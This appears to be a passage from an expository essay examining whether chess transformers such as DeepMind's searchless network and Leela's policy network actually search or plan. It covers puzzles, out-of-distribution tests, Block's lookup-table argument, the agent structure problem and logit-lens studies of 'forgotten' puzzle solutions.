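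A puzzle counted as solved only if the network played every move of the solution. The network keeps nothing from one move to the next, so it had to find each continuation from scratch. The largest network nearly matched AlphaZero with search on the puzzles, but it was 412 Elo points weaker than the Stockfish engine that labelled its training data. At that gap, it should score only about 9 per cent against Stockfish.

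Networks with 7 million or more weights overfit when trained on data from only 10,000 games. With 100,000 games or more, they no longer overfit, and larger networks and larger data sets both gave better results.

On Lichess, the largest network reached a blitz rating (for games of a few minutes) of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and that ratings from two groups that rarely meet may not be comparable. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for networks of this kind. They note that online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings, and that nobody has tested these networks at slow time controls. The network is clearly a very strong blitz player, but the first title of Ruoss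 and colleagues' paper claimed somewhat more than that.

### What runs outside the network

The network doesn't choose a move by itself. An ordinary program lists the legal moves, runs the network once for each, and plays

argmax over *a* of Σ *z* · P(*z* | *s*, *a*),

where P(*z* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that move *a* in position *s* belongs in the bin with winning percentage *z*. This takes about 30 forward passes per turn. The list of legal moves is essential, because training never showed the network an illegal move. When Ruoss and colleagues let a network trained on action values choose from all 1,968 moves that their notation can express, its choice was legal in 0.5 per cent of ordinary test positions. The cloning network needs only one pass, and its choice was legal in 99.5 per cent.

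Under the 2019 definition by Hubinger and colleagues, the program and the network together are an optimizer, because they generate options, score each by its chance of winning and select the best. The version with state values is closer to a conventional chess program, because it uses the rules to play each legal move and scores the resulting position. Both versions search one move deep, without building a tree of further moves and replies.

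Two workarounds also run outside the network, one of them to handle draws by repetition. A chess game is a draw if the same position occurs three times, but the network's input is only the current position, with no record of earlier ones. The program therefore checks whether a move would complete a repetition and, if so, sets that move's score to 50 per cent. This check doesn't help the network avoid being forced into a repetition a few moves later.

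The other workaround uses Stockfish. The labels give 100 per cent to every forced mate, however long it takes, so training doesn't favour quick wins. In one game, a small network could have forced mate in three moves but began a mate in five. It could then keep switching between winning plans until it made a mistake. To prevent this, the program consults Stockfish when the network's five best moves all score above 99 per cent. If Stockfish also evaluates the position as won, the program plays whichever of the five moves Stockfish rates highest. The Lichess games therefore involved some search, but only in positions that the network had practically won.

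### Three meanings of "without search"

If "without search" means that no search program runs while the system plays, the study largely supports the claim. The exceptions are the one-move loop and the help from Stockfish in winning positions, but neither explains how the network reached those positions against strong opponents.

It can also mean that the system learned without search, which is false here, because a search produced every label. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by members of the Leela project, describes the DeepMind study as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer. Leela's own networks also learn from data produced by search. Miłosz and colleagues trained one of these networks further on games against itself, with no search at any point. The best version gained only 16.6 rating points on a base of 2374, so nearly all of its strength still came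 from data produced by search.

Finally, it can mean that nothing like a search happens in the network's layers. Ruoss and colleagues didn't test this. They used no probes or causal interventions, and they write of "explicit search", which doesn't rule out another kind. Their closest evidence comes from changing the number of layers while keeping the number of weights the same. Puzzle accuracy was 55 per cent with two layers, 41 with four, 80 with eight, 81 with 16 and 80 with 32. They don't explain the drop at four layers. They mention that a transformer may learn to repeat a computation across its layers, so more layers might allow a deeper search. But more layers also help a network to build complex features from simple ones, so the gain is weak evidence of search.

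Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead inside Leela's policy network, so a chess network can represent future moves without a search program. It is not yet known whether the DeepMind network also represents them.

### Positions seen and positions possible

Ruoss and colleagues argue that memorization can't explain their results, because nearly every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. The arithmetic supports this, since with about 30 legal moves per position, there are 30⁶ = 729 million possible sequences of three moves by each side, more than the 530 million positions in the training set.

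The number of possible positions is far larger. Suppose each side has only a king, a queen, a rook, a bishop and a knight. These ten pieces can stand on the board in

64 × 63 × 62 × … × 55 ≈ 5.5 × 10¹⁷

ways. Some of these arrangements are illegal, for instance because the kings are next to each other. But even if 99 per cent were illegal, there would be about ten million legal ones for every position in the training set, and this is just one combination of pieces.

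The network couldn't have stored its training data word for word. Each label is a choice among 128 bins, which takes seven bits, so 15.3 billion labels take about 107 billion bits. The network's 270 million weights, at 32 bits each, hold only 8.6 billion bits. To store the labels, it would have to compress them. The compressed version could be much shorter than the full list, because most legal moves are bad, which makes many of the scores easy to predict.

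In a test set of positions from later games between people, 14.7 per cent had also occurred in training, mostly positions from the openings. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions had.

This rules out a lookup table but not heuristics, which also give answers in new cases, as the half-total rule does in the small maze. A chess network could combine thousands of learned patterns, such as an exposed king or two pieces on one diagonal, and apply them to a position nobody has seen.

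Puzzles are better evidence that the network has learned something beyond simple patterns. Each solution is a sequence of moves, nearly always the only good ones, and the right move often looks bad at first. The largest network solved 95.4 per cent of the puzzles. In ordinary games it also made sound sacrifices, such as giving up two pawns so that a third could reach the end of the board. A rule that only counts pieces would reject such moves, but a network that had learned rich patterns might still find them, since the same tactics recur in thousands of games.

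Puzzle skill is also a poor guide to overall chess skill. When Miłosz and colleagues trained Leela's network on puzzles alone, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent, but it became about 258 rating points weaker in games. The extra training apparently led it to play as if every position contained a tactical win.

The DeepMind network's mistakes suggest that its look-ahead, if it has any, is unreliable. Strong players who studied its games for Ruoss and colleagues found that it usually lost to programs because of a single tactical blunder. In one game, it scored a trade of its rook for a knight highly, although Stockfish rated the opponent as better off afterwards. On its next move, the network's score was in line with Stockfish's. If the network had scored the first move by working out where it led and judging the result, its two scores should have been closer. This is only one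 game, but an experimenter could run the same check on millions of positions by comparing each move's score with the scores of the moves that follow it.

Ruoss and colleagues conclude that large transformers can approximate general algorithms and are more than "mere" pattern recognizers. However, they measured how closely the network's outputs match Stockfish's. In Russell and Norvig's terms, the network approximates Stockfish's agent function, but the study provides little evidence about the network's own agent program.

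### Unfamiliar boards

One way to learn more about the agent program is to test a network on positions where patterns from ordinary games no longer apply. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that general language models did worse on such positions and proposed giving the DeepMind networks the same test.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, ran tests of this kind on a network they trained themselves. It also had 270 million weights and learned from the DeepMind data, but by behavioural cloning. Before training, they removed every position in which a side had unusual extra pieces, such as a third queen or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They also let the network choose illegal moves. The table shows how often its choice was legal and how often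 it matched Stockfish's.

| Positions | Legal (%) | Same as Stockfish (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100 | 56.3 |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.5 |
| Puzzles with the removed features | 99.6 | 67.7 |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6 | 30.6 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 |
| Two to four rooks and up to 15 knights | 90.2 | 2.0 |

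Chess960 puts the pieces on the back row in a random order but keeps the aim of the game. The low agreement with Stockfish on these starting positions means little, because a player usually has several good first moves. But on the boards full of knights, the network's move was among Stockfish's ten best only 13.8 per cent of the time. The network had learned the rules of movement well enough to apply them almost anywhere, but it hadn't learned to play well on such boards.

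Whole games showed the same difference. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, at levels 0 to 4 out of 20. It came third of six in ordinary chess, scoring 61 per cent, and fifth in Chess960, scoring 36 per cent. It was 115 rating points stronger than level 2 Stockfish in ordinary chess and 124 points weaker in Chess960.

The researchers also tried Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network came last, behind five levels of a Stockfish variant that supports the Horde rules, but it still won 76 of its 250 games as Black. Those wins don't show that it adapted to a new goal, because it has no input that could indicate the goal, and capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too.

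The network trained by Mészáros and colleagues was much weaker than DeepMind's, with a Lichess rating of about 1550, so these results don't show how well a stronger network would cope. Ruoss and colleagues did test their 9-million-weight network at Chess960, and its rating against programs fell from 2054 to 1539. The Mészáros network's Lichess rating was nearly the same in both games, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on remembered openings and patterns, and so lose as much strength as the network does when the pieces start elsewhere. But the network faced different opponents in the two games on Lichess, so the tournaments are the better comparison.

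These results show a limitation of an amortized policy. Stockfish applies the rules to whatever position is on the board, so it can still calculate what its moves lead to when the back row is shuffled. The network relies on what it learned from searches of ordinary positions, and it can't run a new search when that knowledge no longer applies. Its knowledge of how pieces move carries over to shuffled positions much better than its knowledge of which moves are good.

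The decline doesn't rule out something like search in the layers, because a network that looked several moves ahead but misjudged the unfamiliar positions it reached would also play badly. Puzzles can reduce this problem, since a short forced win depends less on judging unclear positions. The network solved 58.8 per cent of ordinary puzzles from start to finish and 54.7 per cent of those with the removed features. This small loss suggests that much of its tactical skill carries over. But familiar patterns could also explain the result, because a tactic may work in the usual way even with an extra queen on the board. Long forced mates on boards full of knights would be a stricter test.

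### Leela without its search program

The strongest results without a search program now come from Leela. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested a Leela network with 191 million weights, trained on games in which Leela's search examined 600 positions per move. Playing its policy's first choice, the network reached a rating of 2374, compared with 2299 for the largest DeepMind network in the same tournament. It used one forward pass per move and less than a fiftieth of the DeepMind network's computation. Strong play therefore doesn't depend on an outside program that scores every legal move. When Monroe and colleagues used such a program with the network's value output, the rating rose to 2466.

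A real search still makes these networks much stronger. In the tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, 400 search steps per move raised Leela's rating by 566 points, so the policy network alone should score about 4 per cent against the full program. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes another network, rated on a different scale, which rose from 1658 on its policy alone to 3251 with 100,000 search steps per move. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. Both networks had absorbed only part of what a search can find.

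Miłosz and colleagues measured how the Leela network's accuracy depends on the length of a forced mate. The network solved 99.9 per cent of mates in one move, 98.8 in two, 92.6 in three, 77.2 in four and 58.0 in five. Accuracy falls partly because the network has to get more moves right in a longer mate, but the first move itself is also harder to find. A mate in five becomes a mate in four after the right first move, so dividing 58.0 by 77.2 gives a rough estimate of how often the network finds that move, about 75 per cent. The same calculation gives 83 per cent for a mate in four, 94 for three and 99 for two.

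If the layers ran an exhaustive search to a fixed depth, the network should find every mate within that depth and do much worse beyond it. The gradual decline fits a selective look-ahead that often misses the right line, but it also fits pattern recognition, with longer mates being rarer and harder to recognize.

Even when it has a mate in one, the network can give another move a higher probability. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a position in which it gave the mating move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. They split the network's computation into simple features and changed these one at a time. Some features represented familiar tactics, such as a square where a queen could give mate, and others represented which squares the opponent defended. In this position, the network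 seems to have given too much weight to defending one of its own pawns.

Lin and colleagues also found that different candidate moves depended on largely separate sets of features, which the network processed in parallel. It therefore evaluates several moves at once, as the narrow definition of search requires. But playing out each legal move and checking for mate would have given a definite answer here. At least in this position, the network appears to have relied on signs of attack and defence instead.

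## When the mechanism and the behaviour disagree

The DeepMind network often plays the move that Stockfish's search would choose, although nobody has shown that it searches. A network can also look ahead and represent the winning move in its middle layers, but then play a different one. Good moves are therefore limited evidence of search, and finding a lookahead mechanism doesn't guarantee that the network will play the move it finds.

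### A machine with every answer written down

The best-known example of the first case comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which rejects the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to anything a judge might type in a Turing test. In that test, the judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and tries to tell which is which. English has a finite number of words, so people could type only a finite number of conversations in an hour. Block imagines programmers who list every conversation in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by writing down what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences,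 and so on.

The machine would pass any hour-long test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He also describes a man called Jones who plays two grandmasters at once, as White against one and Black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in his game with the other. Jones seems to play brilliant chess, and nobody could tell from his moves alone that he hasn't thought about the position.

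The argument also applies to planning, because neither the machine nor Jones chooses anything for its predicted consequences. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. A similar reply about planning would need a difference in behaviour. In the small maze, the table and the route lister behave differently only outside the listed layouts, for instance when a prize of 12 appears.

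### What size rules out

The obvious objection is that Block's machine could never exist. He puts the number of meaningful 20-word sentences at 10¹⁵, a figure he calls arbitrary, and allows 100 sentences in an hour, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That is a good answer when the target is a definition, but researchers studying a real network want to know what is inside it, so for them the machine's size remains a serious objection.

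Suppose the small maze grows from three choices to 20. It then has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 exits, and with prizes from 0 to 9, a table of layouts would need 10^1,048,576 entries. The knockout program needs 1,048,575 comparisons, which an ordinary computer can make in well under a second, and its code doesn't get any longer than it was for eight exits. So a machine of ordinary size that finds the best route on every layout isn't using a table of layouts.

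Block considers defining intelligence as giving sensible replies without an explosion in the resources required. He points out that this definition sets a condition on the internal processing, which is what he was arguing for. The objection about size is a weak mechanistic criterion, because it depends on knowing how large the program is.

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* works out how many correct answers are enough. A table for *M* inputs has 2*M* entries, counting the outputs. Even with the best possible compression, an entry that occurs *n* times needs log₂(2*M*/*n*) bits each time, so the table takes at least

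Σ *n* · log₂(2*M*/*n*) bits,

where the sum runs over the different entries. If no entry occurs twice, this comes to 2*M* · log₂(2*M*). A program of a million bits (125 kilobytes) that answers about 31,400 such questions correctly is therefore too short to be a table. The post adds that the program may still not compute the intended function, since another function could agree with it on every question tried.

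A compact heuristic passes this test easily. The half-total rule, for example, is as short for 20 choices as for three. Random layouts also make the large maze much easier than it looks. About one exit in ten holds a 9, and the right answer is the leftmost of these. The chance that none of the first 128 exits holds a 9 is 0.9¹²⁸, or about 1.4 in a million. A player can therefore turn left at the first 13 of the 20 forks without looking at the map, then compare only the 128 exits still within reach. This player would probably make no mistakes on 100,000 random layouts. A tester could expose this shortcut by putting the only 9 at the far right. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* recommends questions with varied answers because they take up more room in a table, and such questions would also expose it.

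Many programs mix rules and stored answers. *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits* (2026) describes language models as tables of short computations rather than answers. A reader objected that a model can attend to what it computed at earlier tokens, so a decision in an early layer can guide later layers at later tokens. We can't settle this dispute by looking at a model's size, because a table of short computations can be vastly smaller than a table of answers.

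Block also describes a machine that calculates the movements of every particle in a person's body and so behaves exactly as that person would. Block says that when the person does philosophy, the machine only computes trajectories. This example is less convincing than the table, because the simulation would reproduce every step of the person's reasoning, and one could just as well say that the planning takes place inside it.

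### From behaviour to architecture

Some researchers hope to prove that, under the right conditions, good enough behaviour reveals something about the mechanism. *Agent structure problem* traces the idea to a 2019 post in which Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Such an architecture has, roughly, a world model, a goal and a search for actions that the model predicts will achieve the goal.

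A lookup table isn't a clear counterexample, because something like Block's programmers or the route lister had to fill it in. A generous version of the question therefore counts an architecture found either in the system or in the process that produced it. But a positive answer is then uninformative about trained networks. Training already searches through possible weights, so even a network that contains only heuristics could meet the condition.

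John Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, reformulated the question in terms of systems that steer distant parts of the world, and offered a bounty for progress on it. A commenter suggested a virus as a counterexample, since it can steer a whole population into coughing without pursuing any goal. The commenter also noted a possible reply, that something goal-directed must have built the virus.

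Alex Altair developed the question further with a team of six in early 2024. Altair, in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, proposes running every policy of some class in a wide range of environments and discarding those that perform badly. The environments have to be varied, because in mazes without loops a player can always get out by keeping to the left wall. Tables would survive this filter, so a second filter discards policies whose descriptions are too long. The limit can't be too strict either, or no good policy would be left. The hope is to find a function *f* such that every remaining policy satisfies

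agent structure ≥ *f*(length of program, running time, shortfall from ideal performance).

If such a function existed, one could use a network's size and performance to calculate how much agent structure it must contain. Altair stresses that this is not yet even a conjecture, because most of the terms are undefined. He would find a disproof as exciting as a proof.

Whether the knockout program is a counterexample depends on how one measures structure. Altair's working idea of an agent has three parts: a world model, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their outcomes, and a representation of values. The knockout program is short and finds the best exit in mazes of any size, so it would pass both filters in such mazes, but it has none of the three as a separate part. It would be a counterexample under a measure that requires separate parts, but a looser measure might admit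 many other programs.

*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* proves a modest result of this kind. It treats a policy as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time, and whose last state determines its action. The environment grows in stages that add new starting points and goals. A policy's performance P(*n*) is the sum of its chances of success over all combinations of these at stage *n*. A finite table has to take the same default action on every input it doesn't list, so

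P_table(*n*) ≤ *c* + P_default(*n*),

where *c* is a constant and P_default is the performance of a policy that always takes the default action. If a policy's performance grows faster than that of every such one-action policy, it can't be a table. Its automaton must contain at least two loops that lead to different actions, which allow it to treat endlessly many inputs alike.

A reflex can meet this requirement. A player that goes left whenever the last symbol is 0 and right whenever it is 1 has two such loops. It would do well in any maze with a correct signpost at every fork. The post acknowledges that its result falls far short of showing that a policy is an agent.

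### The logit lens

The evidence for the second case, in which planning machinery doesn't decide the output, comes from Leela's policy network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek, 2026 version) studies this network with the logit lens, a method the writer nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020.

Each layer of a transformer adds something to a running set of activations, and a final stage turns the total into an output. The lens takes the activations after layer *k*, leaves out everything the later layers would add, and passes the result to the final stage. This gives the output the network would produce if its later layers contributed nothing. In Leela, each layer also rescales the activations after adding to them, so Sandmann and colleagues remove the later additions but keep the rescaling:

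*p*ₖ = *g*( *N*( … *N*(*h*ₖ) … ) ).

Here *h*ₖ stands for the activations after layer *k*, *N* for a rescaling step and *g* for the final stage. The result, *p*ₖ, assigns a probability to every legal move.

To test whether these probabilities were meaningful, Sandmann and colleagues had the layers play against one another. The rating rose from 351 before the first layer to about 1,000 in the middle, 1,670 after the fourteenth layer and 2,268 after the fifteenth and last. In one puzzle, the preferred move changed from a queen move to a capture, then a check, then a quiet rook move, and then the correct knight sacrifice.

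### Forgotten puzzles

In other puzzles, the network ranks the correct move first in a middle layer but not in the final layer. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They kept only those where the network, once given the correct first move, assigned each of its later moves in the solution a probability above 50 per cent.

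About 87 per cent of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, 77 per cent begin with a check, and 46 per cent end in checkmate. In 68 per cent of cases, the network plays a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues then repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles and still found signs of look-ahead. Altering the activations on the third move's square had an unusually large effect on the correct first move. Probes could decode the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. In 61.6 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, cutting a single link in one attention head, from the third move's square to the first move's square, had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 links together.

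In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. Each position is a separate input, so the comparison shows that the network can recognize the better move once it has been played, but not that it had that judgement available when it chose.

The flaw doesn't seem to be in what training rewards. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on these puzzles, an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits went to the correct move. Training on these positions would have taught the network to play the solution, but they probably never came up.

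Sandmann and colleagues blame a preference for safe play. They measured how much each layer favours a feature *c* of the position, such as the safety of the player's own king, by

Δ*c* = Σ *p*(*m*) · [ *c*(after move *m*) − *c*(now) ],

where the sum runs over the legal moves and *p*(*m*) is the probability the layer gives to move *m*. The values of *c* come from an old version of Stockfish with hand-written rules. Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent, while late layers gave more weight to the player's own safety.

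To test whether this preference causes the forgetting, they calculated which change in the activations would make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and added it just before the last layer. They chose the strength of the change on a different set of puzzles. The altered network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. Changes in random directions helped far less.

### Did the network ever rely on the solution?

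The lens might show solutions that the network did not find by look-ahead. The network's middle layers favour checks and captures, which are often the solutions to puzzles. If one of six forcing moves is correct and the layers favour three of the six in turn, the correct move will be among those three half the time by chance. Sandmann and colleagues collected positions where some layer was right, so their set would also include these chance matches.

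They have two answers. In 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the solution survives until the last step of the last layer, which is more than a passing preference. They also cut the single attention link in puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and the correct move ranked first just before the last layer. The move lost first place in 29.9 per cent of these, so in those cases the solution that the lens showed did depend on look-ahead. In the other 70 per cent, the move stayed first, either because the information had other routes or because the network ranked the move first for simpler reasons.

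The steering result also has another possible explanation. Steering seems to make the network favour bolder moves in general, which helps on puzzles full of sacrifices. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the unaltered network failed 1,140. With the same steering, it solved 519 of these but failed 129 that it had solved before. It solved 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles in the set, but also 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had ever solved. These rates imply about 450 forgotten puzzles and 690 never solved, so nearly half of the new solutions (about 240 of 519) were to puzzles with no earlier solution to recover. The higher rate for forgotten puzzles fits the idea of a suppressed answer, but the correct move in those puzzles may also have been closer to being the network's top choice, so that a smaller change was enough to select it.

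The last layer may be weighing the result of look-ahead against other evidence and giving too little weight to sacrifices, in which case "override" would also be the wrong word for what it does. The layer adds about 600 rating points in ordinary play, so its corrections must usually be improvements.

Pairs of positions could help decide between these readings. An experimenter could make a second version of each forgotten puzzle by moving one distant piece so that the sacrifice no longer works. If the middle layers favour the sacrifice equally often in both versions, they favour sacrifices in general and haven't calculated this one. If they favour it only where it works, the network had computed the solution and then lost it. The same pairs would show whether steering restores only sound sacrifices or produces unsound ones too.

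On the present evidence, look-ahead contributes to the correct move in many forgotten puzzles, and in some of them it is the reason the move leads until the last layer. How many is still unclear. Forgotten puzzles also occur in other Leela networks, but Sandmann and colleagues ran their interventions on only one network. They also cite studies of language models in which late layers replace a correct answer that appeared in middle layers, for instance when the prompt contains misleading examples.

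### Weighing failures and mechanisms

A failed test is evidence against planning, but its strength depends on how often a planner would fail. Suppose a planner solves 90 per cent of a set of puzzles and a heuristic player solves 60 per cent. If a network is equally likely to be either, one failure lowers the probability that it is a planner to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4), or 20 per cent. But if the puzzle involves a sacrifice, and a cautious planner fails 30 per cent of those while the heuristic player still fails 40 per cent, the probability falls only to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.4), or 43 per cent. Fifty failures of the same kind may have a single cause, such as excessive caution, so they shouldn't count as fifty separate pieces of evidence.

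A mechanism can also have a large effect without deciding the move. In one forgotten mate in two, the network gave the correct move a probability of 5.8 per cent, which fell to 1.0 per cent when Sandmann and colleagues cut the attention link. Look-ahead had made the move almost six times as likely, but the network still gave another move a higher probability, so a researcher who knew only about the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move.

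To predict a network's actions, researchers also have to measure how strongly the mechanism influences them compared with the rest of the network. Bush and colleagues did this for their Sokoban agent, which usually followed a plan after they had edited it. Leela's moves also depend on the program around the network. With enough external search, the full engine solves the forgotten puzzles, but it needs more search than if it took its move probabilities from the second-to-last layer.
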